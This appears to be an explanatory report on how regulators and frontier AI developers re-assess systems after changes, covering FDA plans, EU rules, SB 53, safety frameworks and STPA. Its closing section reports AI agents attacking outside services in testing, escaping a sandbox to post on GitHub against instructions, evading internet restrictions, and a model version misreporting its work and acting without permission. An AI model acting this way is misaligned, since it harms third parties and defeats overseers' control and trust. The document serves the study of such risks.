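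Reviewing generated text also takes time. If an engineer spends five minutes on each of 183 unsafe control actions, one review takes about 15 hours, or roughly two working days in every sprint. A tired reviewer may start approving entries after a glance. Siddique reports that some vendors and consultants promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 per cent. Managers who believe such promises might cut the hours the reviewer needs, and product teams already face pressure to launch.

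Automatic checks catch only some problems. Tetteh and colleagues' tool checks for vague wording, unverified standards and missing links. While errors remain, it blocks the report from being exported as a PDF or emailed unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block. These checks could catch a vague constraint such as "the system should be safe", but not a precise, well-formatted one that nobody has thought through.

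A team can make an empty update easier to spot by recording the work as well as the conclusion. For the heavier gripper, the entry would name the assumption (that the arm stops within 8 cm), the engineer who checked it, and the new braking test. If the entry contains only a revised paragraph, the reviewer knows the test still has to be done.

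## How do regulators approve a product that keeps changing?

A regulator usually approves one version of a product, based on evidence about that version. If the maker later changes the product in a way that could affect safety, it may have to apply for a new approval. A company that retrains its model every month could spend most of the year waiting for decisions about versions it has already replaced.

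Some regulators approve certain future changes when they approve the original product. Others let developers release changes without approval but require them to reassess the risks and report what they find.

### The FDA approves some changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In 2019 it proposed an exception for devices that use machine learning, and in December 2022 Congress wrote the idea into law. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another submission.

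The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 edition is now the final guidance and keeps the same three parts. Unlike the 2022 law, the guidance is not binding.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and how well the changed device should perform. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It also states the results a new version must achieve before release. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For traceability, the manufacturer should also link each planned change to the methods that apply to it.

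One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure from a patient monitor and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original model detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the plan allows that rate to fall by up to 3 percentage points.

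In the description of modifications, the developers would then commit to significantly fewer false alarms and a detection rate of at least 87 per cent. The protocol would require test data that they had never used in training, generally from different hospitals. In the impact assessment, they would identify the main danger, that a model trained to sound fewer alarms may stay silent in an emergency, and cite the detection-rate test as the check against it.

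Suppose the retrained model detects 895 of 1,000 emergencies in the test, or 89.5 per cent. If the original 90 per cent is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the new rate runs from about 87.6 to 91.4 per cent. The whole interval is above 87 per cent, so the model passes if false alarms have also fallen enough. If it had detected 358 of 400 emergencies, the rate would still be 89.5 per cent, but the interval would start at about 86.5 per cent and the model would fail. The manufacturer therefore has to set both the pass mark and the size of the test in advance. If a model fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the result and keep the old version in use.

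The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If the manufacturer compared each new version only with the latest, five updates that each lowered the detection rate by 2 percentage points would all pass, and the rate would fall from 90 to 80 per cent. Comparing with the original would stop the decline at the second update. The robot arm's clearance was used up by the same kind of gradual loss.

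An updated model can meet its target for average performance and still miss patients whom the old model would have caught. The FDA suggests that manufacturers say how they will test high-risk groups of patients. It also asks whether they will run the new model on data from earlier patients and tell users about clinically important differences. Running the new model on that data would reveal these misses, called negative flips, but the question is one of many in an appendix, and the FDA notes that not all of them apply to every device.

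### Changes that fall outside a plan

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also recommends that plans include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider plans in which the software updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates. The table gives some of the FDA's hypothetical examples.

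| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with almost the same detection rate | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for healthcare providers | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
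| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

The ventilator example shows that the manufacturer has to make even a listed change in the way it promised. A significant departure from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or go to court. The manufacturer usually needs a new submission to change the plan itself.

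In the first example, the manufacturer retrained the alarm model and found that its detection and false alarm rates had not changed. But the model could now predict instability, and the manufacturer wanted to advertise this. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the FDA would need to review the new claim. Someone happened to notice the new ability, which the planned measurements alone would not have revealed.

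### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in hiring and some safety components of other products. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires another assessment. *Recital 128* describes this as a change that may affect the system's compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change in its intended purpose.

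Article 43(4) of the Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Their changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, the original conformity assessment covered them, and the technical documentation includes them. If the robot arm's hand detector were a high-risk system that adjusted itself to each warehouse's lighting, the exception would apply only if the provider had described the permitted adjustments before selling it.

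The recital describes such learning as automatic, so it does not clearly cover a detector that engineers retrain and release as a new version. However, the Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment, and this exclusion could cover scheduled retraining. A provider would still need to describe the retraining precisely, because a plan to "improve detection" would give an assessor very little to examine.

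Medical devices are harder still because the EU's Medical Device Regulation also applies to them. In *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how the two sets of rules treat a device that keeps learning. A manufacturer with an FDA-authorised plan could therefore be unsure whether an update covered by that plan needs a new assessment in Europe.

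Providers do not yet have to follow these rules for high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). So there is no record of how providers or authorities distinguish substantial changes from minor ones in practice.

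### Updating a risk assessment under the EU Code of Practice

A different part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its duties on providers have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the models' capabilities. Providers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a *Safety & Security Chapter*.

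A company that signs the Code writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risks in general. For each model, it sends a Model Report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. In the report, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This resembles recording the assumptions behind the robot arm's speed limit, so that an engineer can tell when a change makes one of them false.

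The company must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It also runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework, such as a date, an amount of training computation or a wider release. If those tests, monitoring or incidents raise concerns, it must broaden or deepen its investigation, or repeat the full assessment. It can keep any parts of the previous assessment that are still appropriate.

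| Work | When the company must do it |
|---|---|
| Lighter tests | At trigger points it sets in its framework |
| Full assessment and updated Model Report | When it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds |
| Full assessment and updated Model Report for its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if it has grounds to doubt the framework |

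The grounds for updating a Model Report include a material change in what the model can do, how people use it or which tools it can access. Serious incidents and near misses also count, even if they involve a similar model from another company. A better testing method counts too if it casts doubt on the earlier results. The company may therefore have to repeat its analysis even if nobody has changed the model.

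The deadline depends on how the change happened. If a company gives its model a web browser and this undermines its justification, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing that version. If users discover that an existing model can do something dangerous, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report. It would presumably need to restrict the model sooner, because the Code also requires it to keep the risks acceptable.

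A company can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as at least as safe as a reference model that meets the Code's criteria. Once the company confirms an updated report, it must give the AI Office access within five business days. The AI Office can allow up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

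CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But the Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve a change before release. The company assesses the risk, decides whether it is acceptable and then gives the AI Office its reasons.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It requires frontier developers, companies that train models with very large amounts of computation, to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers details such as the model's release date, intended uses and supported languages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

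According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), catastrophic risk concerns a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and to which the model materially contributed. A change that made a model much more likely to give bad medical advice to one person at a time might therefore not affect the catastrophic risk assessment.

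The law doesn't define "substantially modified". A developer could reasonably apply the phrase to a model with new weights but be unsure whether it covers a model with the same weights and a new tool. Large developers must also have a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. They must review it at least once a year and publish any "material modification", with a justification, within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the law doesn't define this term either.

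Some duties apply regardless of how large a change is judged to be. In California, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) gives the interval as three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A fixed reporting date is useful because a company can't postpone it by calling every update minor, although it can still report that its assessment has not changed.

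### The UN's rules on vehicle software

In Europe and Japan, an authority approves each type of vehicle before manufacturers sell it, often under rules agreed at the United Nations. The US lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo did not need this kind of approval for the software release that led to its school-bus recall.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to vehicles. A manufacturer must have a system for managing updates, and an authority audits that system and certifies it for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether the software affects anything the vehicle's approval depends on, or adds a function the vehicle lacked when the authority approved it. The manufacturer must record this assessment even if it finds no effect. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must ask the authority for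 an extension or a new approval.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car controls its own steering and speed on motorways and similar roads. The manufacturer must give the approval authority a documented argument, much like a safety case, that its design deals with the system's hazards. It must then monitor the system in use and report critical incidents, such as collisions. UN working groups have drafted broader rules for automated driving systems that would require an explicit safety case and regular in-service reporting.

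These rules treat an update differently from a new hazard in software that has not changed. A manufacturer that retrains a pedestrian detector has to ask whether the approval still applies. If cars already on the road begin to fail because a city has changed its road markings, there has been no update, so the authority depends on the manufacturer's monitoring to learn of the problem.

### Who decides that a change is large enough?

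Under all these rules, the company makes the first decision. The rules differ in how much a regulator has decided in advance and in whether anyone outside the company can correct a mistake before people use the new version.

| Rules | What the company compares the change with | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Specific changes and test results that the FDA has authorised | The FDA reviews the plan beforehand and can take action if the company departs from it |
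| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The original conformity assessment and intended purpose | An independent body for some systems, and national authorities after release |
| EU Code of Practice | The company's own justification that the risks are acceptable | The AI Office receives the updated report |
| SB 53 | The undefined term "substantially modified" | The public can read the report, and the state can seek penalties from large developers |
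| UN Regulation No. 156 | The vehicle's existing approval | An authority audits the update process and reviews changes that affect the approval |

The FDA's approach leaves the least room for interpretation. The manufacturer of the intensive care alarm can't decide after a test that 85 per cent is close enough to the required 87. Under SB 53, a company decides what "substantially" means, and it may do so when its new version is ready and a competitor has just released its own.

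### Can developers judge their own changes fairly?

The objection to letting companies classify their own changes is that they have a reason to call a change small, since a new submission costs money and may delay a release. Boeing, for example, described MCAS as a minor modification. The regulator may never examine the most important mistakes, because a company that wrongly classes a change as minor doesn't submit it.

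Defenders of self-assessment can reply that regulators couldn't review every change. The drafting chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, but even a unit that size would struggle to repeat the tests for every update from several large developers. Reviewing everything would also delay safety fixes. If Waymo had needed approval for its school-bus update, the faulty software would probably have stayed on the road longer.

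A developer knows its product better than a regulator does. It can see which data changed, which tests failed and what the engineers were trying to achieve. This is a good reason for the developer to do the analysis, but a weaker reason to let it alone decide whether an analysis is necessary, since Boeing's engineers also knew far more about MCAS than the FAA did.

Penalties give companies some reason to be honest, but they work only if someone discovers the mistake. The FDA's quality rules require device manufacturers to document even the changes that need no submission, and makers of devices that need the FDA's strictest form of approval must also report those changes periodically. An inspector can therefore look at a sample of changes that the company considered minor. The EU Code requires a change log for each updated Model Report, which helps the AI Office follow reported changes. The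 Code doesn't give the AI Office a similar list of changes that the company thought too small for an update.

Independent evaluators can also reduce the company's control over the evidence. Under the Code, a company that has used none must explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions for going without one. Evaluators are most useful if they can examine a changed model before the company decides that the change is minor, because if they are called in only for major changes, they have no chance to disagree with that decision.

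A regulator could combine these methods by setting numerical limits for foreseeable changes, fixing dates for a full reassessment, and checking other changes at random. The company would still make most of the decisions, but it would have fewer opportunities to avoid review by describing a change in a convenient way.

### New abilities that no plan mentions

A plan made in advance works for the intensive care alarm because the alarm does only one task. Its manufacturer can list the ways it might improve, count missed emergencies and false alarms, and recognise that use on a different kind of patient needs another review. The device may still surprise its makers, as it did when it learned to predict instability, but doctors receive only the kind of output the manufacturer built into it.

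Suppose a developer wrote the same kind of plan for a language model. The developer plans to retrain the model to repair more software bugs, and the new version must solve at least 70 per cent of a set of repair tasks without getting worse at any other listed task. The retrained model passes, but it may also have become much better at finding weaknesses in other people's software, which an intruder could exploit. The developer would discover this only if the plan included a test for it.

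The FDA can set boundaries based on a device's intended use, because a manufacturer needs permission to market an alarm for predicting emergencies. But a language model's new ability can be dangerous even if its developer never advertises it, because users can ask the model for anything and may discover the ability before the developer does. General-purpose models also have so many uses that a plan specific enough to test would leave most of them out.

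The EU Code deals with this difficulty more directly. Companies must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, and a material change in ability, planned or not, can require a new assessment. This gives companies less certainty than an FDA plan does. The alarm's manufacturer knows in advance which results will allow it to release an update, but the developer of a language model may find after training that it needs new safeguards. Open-ended testing can also miss an ability, especially if testers have only a few weeks to find it and users have months.

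A regulator could still authorise part of the response in advance. For the bug-repairing model, the regulator and the developer might agree that any version scoring above a certain level on hacking tests must stay inside the company until someone has analysed the new risks. They would need to have thought of hacking, but they wouldn't need to predict which round of training would produce that score. Frontier AI developers have adopted similar thresholds in their own policies, but they choose these themselves and can usually change them without a regulator's permission.

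## When do frontier AI developers re-analyse a model?

Frontier AI developers re-analyse a model mainly before they release it, after a set period, or when tests suggest that it may have become dangerously capable. They describe these triggers in safety frameworks, their published policies for managing severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which covered when or how often to evaluate a model.

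### The first triggers were compute and time

The early frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computation and an algorithm that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, combined model size, amount of data, algorithmic progress and computation into one figure. Google DeepMind roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

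Developers can calculate effective compute before they know what a model can do, which makes it convenient for scheduling tests. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's policy required them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would mean six rounds of tests under OpenAI's draft, three under Anthropic's policy and two under Google DeepMind's target.

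A developer can also improve a model after its main training with little extra computation, by fine-tuning it on new examples or giving it better tools. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore added a three-month limit on the time between analyses.

Which limit comes first depends on the pace of development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute would double in 3.8 months, quadruple in 7.6 and grow sixfold in 9.8, so the three-month limit would usually come first. The compute trigger would matter more during a single large training run, when effective compute might pass several of these multiples within three months.

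Anthropic missed its three-month limit in 2024, when it finished a round of evaluations three days late, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The delay itself hardly mattered, but the company then extended the limit to six months because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods.

### What the frameworks require in 2026

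Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with no compute trigger. The report covers all publicly released models, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports by automating research or pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It is closer to a safety case than a list of test scores would be, because for each threat Anthropic must describe the evidence about its models, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

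Anthropic doesn't have to publish a Risk Report for every new release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. It may make that determination some time after employees begin using the model.

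Anthropic's policy commits the company more firmly to reporting than to safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that Anthropic does not treat the goals in its safety roadmap as hard commitments.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model at the Critical level could create unprecedented routes to such harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

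The second document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described it as applying parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. OpenAI will reassess a model and update its report if it has reason to think the grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

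OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. The EU Code's version of this exception is narrower because it also requires the model's tendencies and access to tools to be unchanged. OpenAI's general rule could cover a change in either, but only if someone notices it. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments, such as when it releases an updated model, but it does not commit to doing so.

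Wider access also triggers re-analysis. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release outside the company. The second review is necessary even if the model's weights have not changed since the first.

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind does a full assessment before a model's first release outside the company, although it can exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After a later round of training, it checks the new version's size, origins and scores on general tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and this could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks. The framework no longer sets the interval between assessments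 as a multiple of compute or a number of months.

This rule is a form of change impact analysis, but it is triggered by increases in ability. If an update left a model's knowledge of biology unchanged but made it refuse fewer dangerous requests, general tests might show no improvement, in which case the rule would not require a new full assessment. Google DeepMind could still discover the problem through monitoring and revise its safety case.

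| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | None | None in the Governance Framework | None |
| Time | Risk Report every three to six months | Decision every six months on whether to update reports for its most capable models | No fixed interval for models |
| New release | Separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Evaluation before release | Full assessment before the first release, then checks after further training |
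| Capability or risk threshold | Separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Further assessment and a response plan at an "alert threshold" |
| Incident | Not listed as a trigger | Can require a new assessment | Can lead to a revised safety case |

Anthropic deals with legal duties in separate documents, so an incident may still lead it to repeat an assessment.

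### How much can change between analyses?

One way to judge an interval between analyses is by how far AI models could advance before it ends. A common measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) in *t* months.

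| Time since the last analysis | Growth in task length | A 10-hour limit becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 17 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 28 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 34 hours |

The seven-month row applies to Anthropic's Risk Reports. A report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so its information can be about seven months old if the next report comes six months later. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model in the meantime, a separate analysis should cover it.

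The result is sensitive to the doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated it at 89 days for the period since 2024, which means about a doubling in three months and a quadrupling in six. Both estimates describe the best models available at each date. A single model with fixed weights does not improve at this rate, although better tools can make it more capable.

A developer can allow for growth between tests by setting its warning threshold below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's first framework called for tests that would give a warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a dangerous level. Suppose analysts decide that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks. A developer that tests every three months then needs a threshold of about 24 hours (40 ÷ 1.7),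 and one that tests every six months needs a threshold of about 14 hours (40 ÷ 2.8). A developer that tests less often must therefore take precautions with weaker models, or accept that a model may become dangerous between tests.

This calculation assumes smooth growth, and developers have found it hard to set such a buffer. Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer in effective compute. In 2024 the company reported that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to provide that buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It dropped the figure in the same revision that extended the time limit to six months. Google DeepMind now says it may test more often, or move its alarms, if progress suggests that the buffer is too small.

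Task length is also only a proxy for hazard. A model could spend 30 hours tidying a database without endangering anyone, and a short answer may be all that an attacker needs to finish solving a problem. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are a poor guide to a model's skill in biology or persuasion. The danger also depends on who can use the model, what it controls and how well its safeguards work. A model that succeeds half the time may be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, even if it is too unreliable for an employer.

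The measure is also becoming less useful for the strongest models. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. METR could not reliably confirm that a model had gone from 17 to 28 hours.

### When a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold

A capability threshold is useful as a trigger only if the developer can tell when a model has reached it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it had to do that analysis whether or not it thought the model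 had reached the threshold.

Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. Under the July 2026 version, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. Anthropic says the threshold is difficult to put into practice. Unless the company predicts a doubling, it will recognise it only after progress has sped up, which is late for a safety trigger.

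OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. In August 2026, its model Astra performed well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical at that point, but it tightened security while it continued testing. This approach allows a developer to act before danger is proven, but it sometimes restricts a model that is less capable than it seems.

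Google DeepMind's alert thresholds give it time to investigate before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and prepares a response. If the model is still far from that level and its risks remain acceptable, the company may raise the threshold. This can correct a threshold that was set too low, but repeated increases could use up the gap between the threshold and the dangerous level, much as two acceptable changes used up the robot arm's clearance.

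### Capability testing and hazard analysis

A capability test covers only what someone has already thought to test. If a model fails every time a developer tests whether it can break into a well-defended network, that is useful evidence about whether criminals could use it for such attacks. But it doesn't show what could happen if employees let the model edit the software that monitors its behaviour. To find that hazard, an analyst has to ask what the model can control, who checks its work and what information those people receive.

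The analyst then needs tests to find out whether the model could edit the monitor without anyone noticing, and whether it ever tries, because a diagram of the company can't show either. So hazard analysis helps a developer decide what to test, and the analyst uses the test results to judge which loss scenarios are realistic.

Frontier AI developers already base their capability thresholds on some hazard analysis, but outsiders can't easily judge how thorough it was. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and working out the minimum capabilities each would require. Anthropic's Risk Reports must give the company's criteria for choosing which threats to assess. OpenAI develops risk scenarios and tests its models against them.

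In 2025, Mylius examined how frontier AI developers described hazard identification in their safety frameworks. The developers mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but he found no systematic method.

None of the three companies' 2026 frameworks describes a method for identifying new risks. Google DeepMind (2025) said that its assessments include "systematic risk identification", but the risk identification passage in version 3.1 lists only sources of information, such as internal lists of risks, staff expertise and outside research. OpenAI refers to "a variety of structured processes" without naming any. Anthropic promises to explain which threats it assesses, but does not set out a method for finding new ones. Any of them may use such a method privately or describe one elsewhere.

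### Mylius's case for STPA

Like Rismani and colleagues, Mylius argues that developers can analyse the system around a model without knowing how the model works internally. That system includes filters on user requests, monitors on model outputs, identity checks, and procedures for responding to incidents. The hazard may come from how these parts interact, as with the Mars Polar Lander.

He expects STPA to improve the existing frameworks as well. If a loss scenario depends on a model having a certain ability, the developer knows to set a threshold for that ability and test for it. If an unsafe control action could occur because a team lacks information, the developer knows what to monitor. Analysts would then use the test results to update their assumptions about what the model can do.

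Mylius also thinks STPA would make re-analysis easier. When a developer changes a model or how people use it, analysts could use the control structure to find the commands the change affects, then follow trace links to the relevant parts of the safety case. They could also reuse some of the analysis for other products and threats. This could save a lot of work if developers keep the control structure and the links up to date, which other industries have found difficult.

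He accepts that systematic methods other than STPA might find the same causes. He thinks that even if AI companies never write safety cases strong enough to give high assurance, they would make better decisions if they knew more about how a loss could happen.

### Objections to using STPA

One objection is that STPA involves too much process for companies that work quickly. Mylius replies that analysts can concentrate on the worst losses. They would still need a detailed control structure, but in the third step they could look only for unsafe control actions that might lead to those losses. This makes each analysis less work, although the team would still have to update the control structure whenever the company changed its tools or safeguards.

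Mylius argues that the effort spent on hazard analysis should be proportionate to the possible harm. He also cites evidence that software defects become exponentially more expensive to fix later in development. Menzies and colleagues found little support for that claim in the 171 projects they studied, so the argument from possible harm is stronger. A company might reasonably spend several months analysing a route to mass casualties even if late software fixes were cheap.

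Companies may also lack people who know the method. Mylius points to training courses and outside experts, and estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks. An AI researcher with no such background would presumably need longer.

STPA relies on judgement and produces no probabilities, which critics may see as a weakness. Mylius answers that there is little data on severe harm from frontier AI and no precedent for some of the worst outcomes, so expert judgement may be the best guide available. This is a good defence of using STPA to find hazards, but it is less helpful when a company has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release a model, because that decision depends on likelihood as well as severity.

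The last objection is that developers' existing methods may already be good enough. Mylius replies that nobody can easily check this if the methods aren't systematic. STPA partly solves this problem, because a reviewer can check whether the analysts considered every command in the control structure. The reviewer could still miss commands left out of the control structure, and developers would still need open-ended testing to find new skills.

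### The proposed pilot

Mylius recommends that a company with no structured method try STPA on a small scale first:

1. The company chooses one threat that concerns it and assigns one or two people to analyse it.
2. These analysts learn STPA if they don't already know it.
3. They interview people who know how the system works and how the company uses it, and draw the control structure.
4. They list the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios.
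5. The company reviews the findings, puts them in order of priority and compares them with the hazards its current methods have found.
6. It assesses the impact of any new hazards and develops safeguards, and the analysts repeat the STPA to see whether the safeguards work.
7. The company weighs the cost of the pilot against the new loss scenarios it found and the severity of the losses involved.

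The comparison in step 5 would be more informative than Google's claim about the incidents STPA could have prevented, because the analysts would not know which hazards later caused harm. It would be fairer if the analysts finished their own list before seeing the company's.

The plan does not measure how much work a new model would create, because the repeat in step 6 checks new safeguards and the model may stay the same. After the next major round of training, the company could ask one analyst to update the old analysis and another to start a new one. Comparing the hours each spent, and listing any hazards that only the second analyst found, would show whether updating saves enough time to justify the hazards it misses.

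## What did OpenAI change after the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services during testing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models were still in development, so the harm came before any release review. OpenAI's rules dealt mainly with later stages. Its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI applied the risk assessments in its Governance Framework to released models and, in some cases, to models its employees used. A model still in testing and not rated Critical could fall outside both.

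### An earlier model that left its sandbox

OpenAI had already seen its tests miss this kind of hazard. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which some employees had used. When earlier models met a barrier in their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, they stopped and reported back, but this model often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post them on the website GitHub, so the model got round the sandbox's restrictions and posted them there.

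OpenAI paused employees' access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access some weeks before the post appeared on 20 July.

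OpenAI's re-analysis after an incident led to a new test and a new safeguard. The replay is limited evidence because it covered only failures that people had already noticed, and because a model doesn't repeat the same actions every time.

The model's persistence also cast doubt on whether sandboxes elsewhere would contain a model. OpenAI wrote in August that its monitoring had focused on employees' use of models and on large training runs, and had not covered every test in which a model used tools. If analysts had recorded each place where safety depended on a sandbox, the earlier escape would have given them a reason to check every one, though this is much easier to see after the attack.

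### The pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a longer list of measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while researchers studied smaller ones. OpenAI cited the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it also stressed that the measures were part of a general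 tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the attack. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, as it reported the next month in *Path to Astra*.

In September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had begun to strengthen those restrictions only weeks before. This time it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

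Days later, OpenAI dropped the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's tests showed that this version was more often dishonest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The robot arm's retrained detector had also lost something the old version did well, but OpenAI's tests caught Astra's regression before release. The company hoped to train the same base model again and release a later version.

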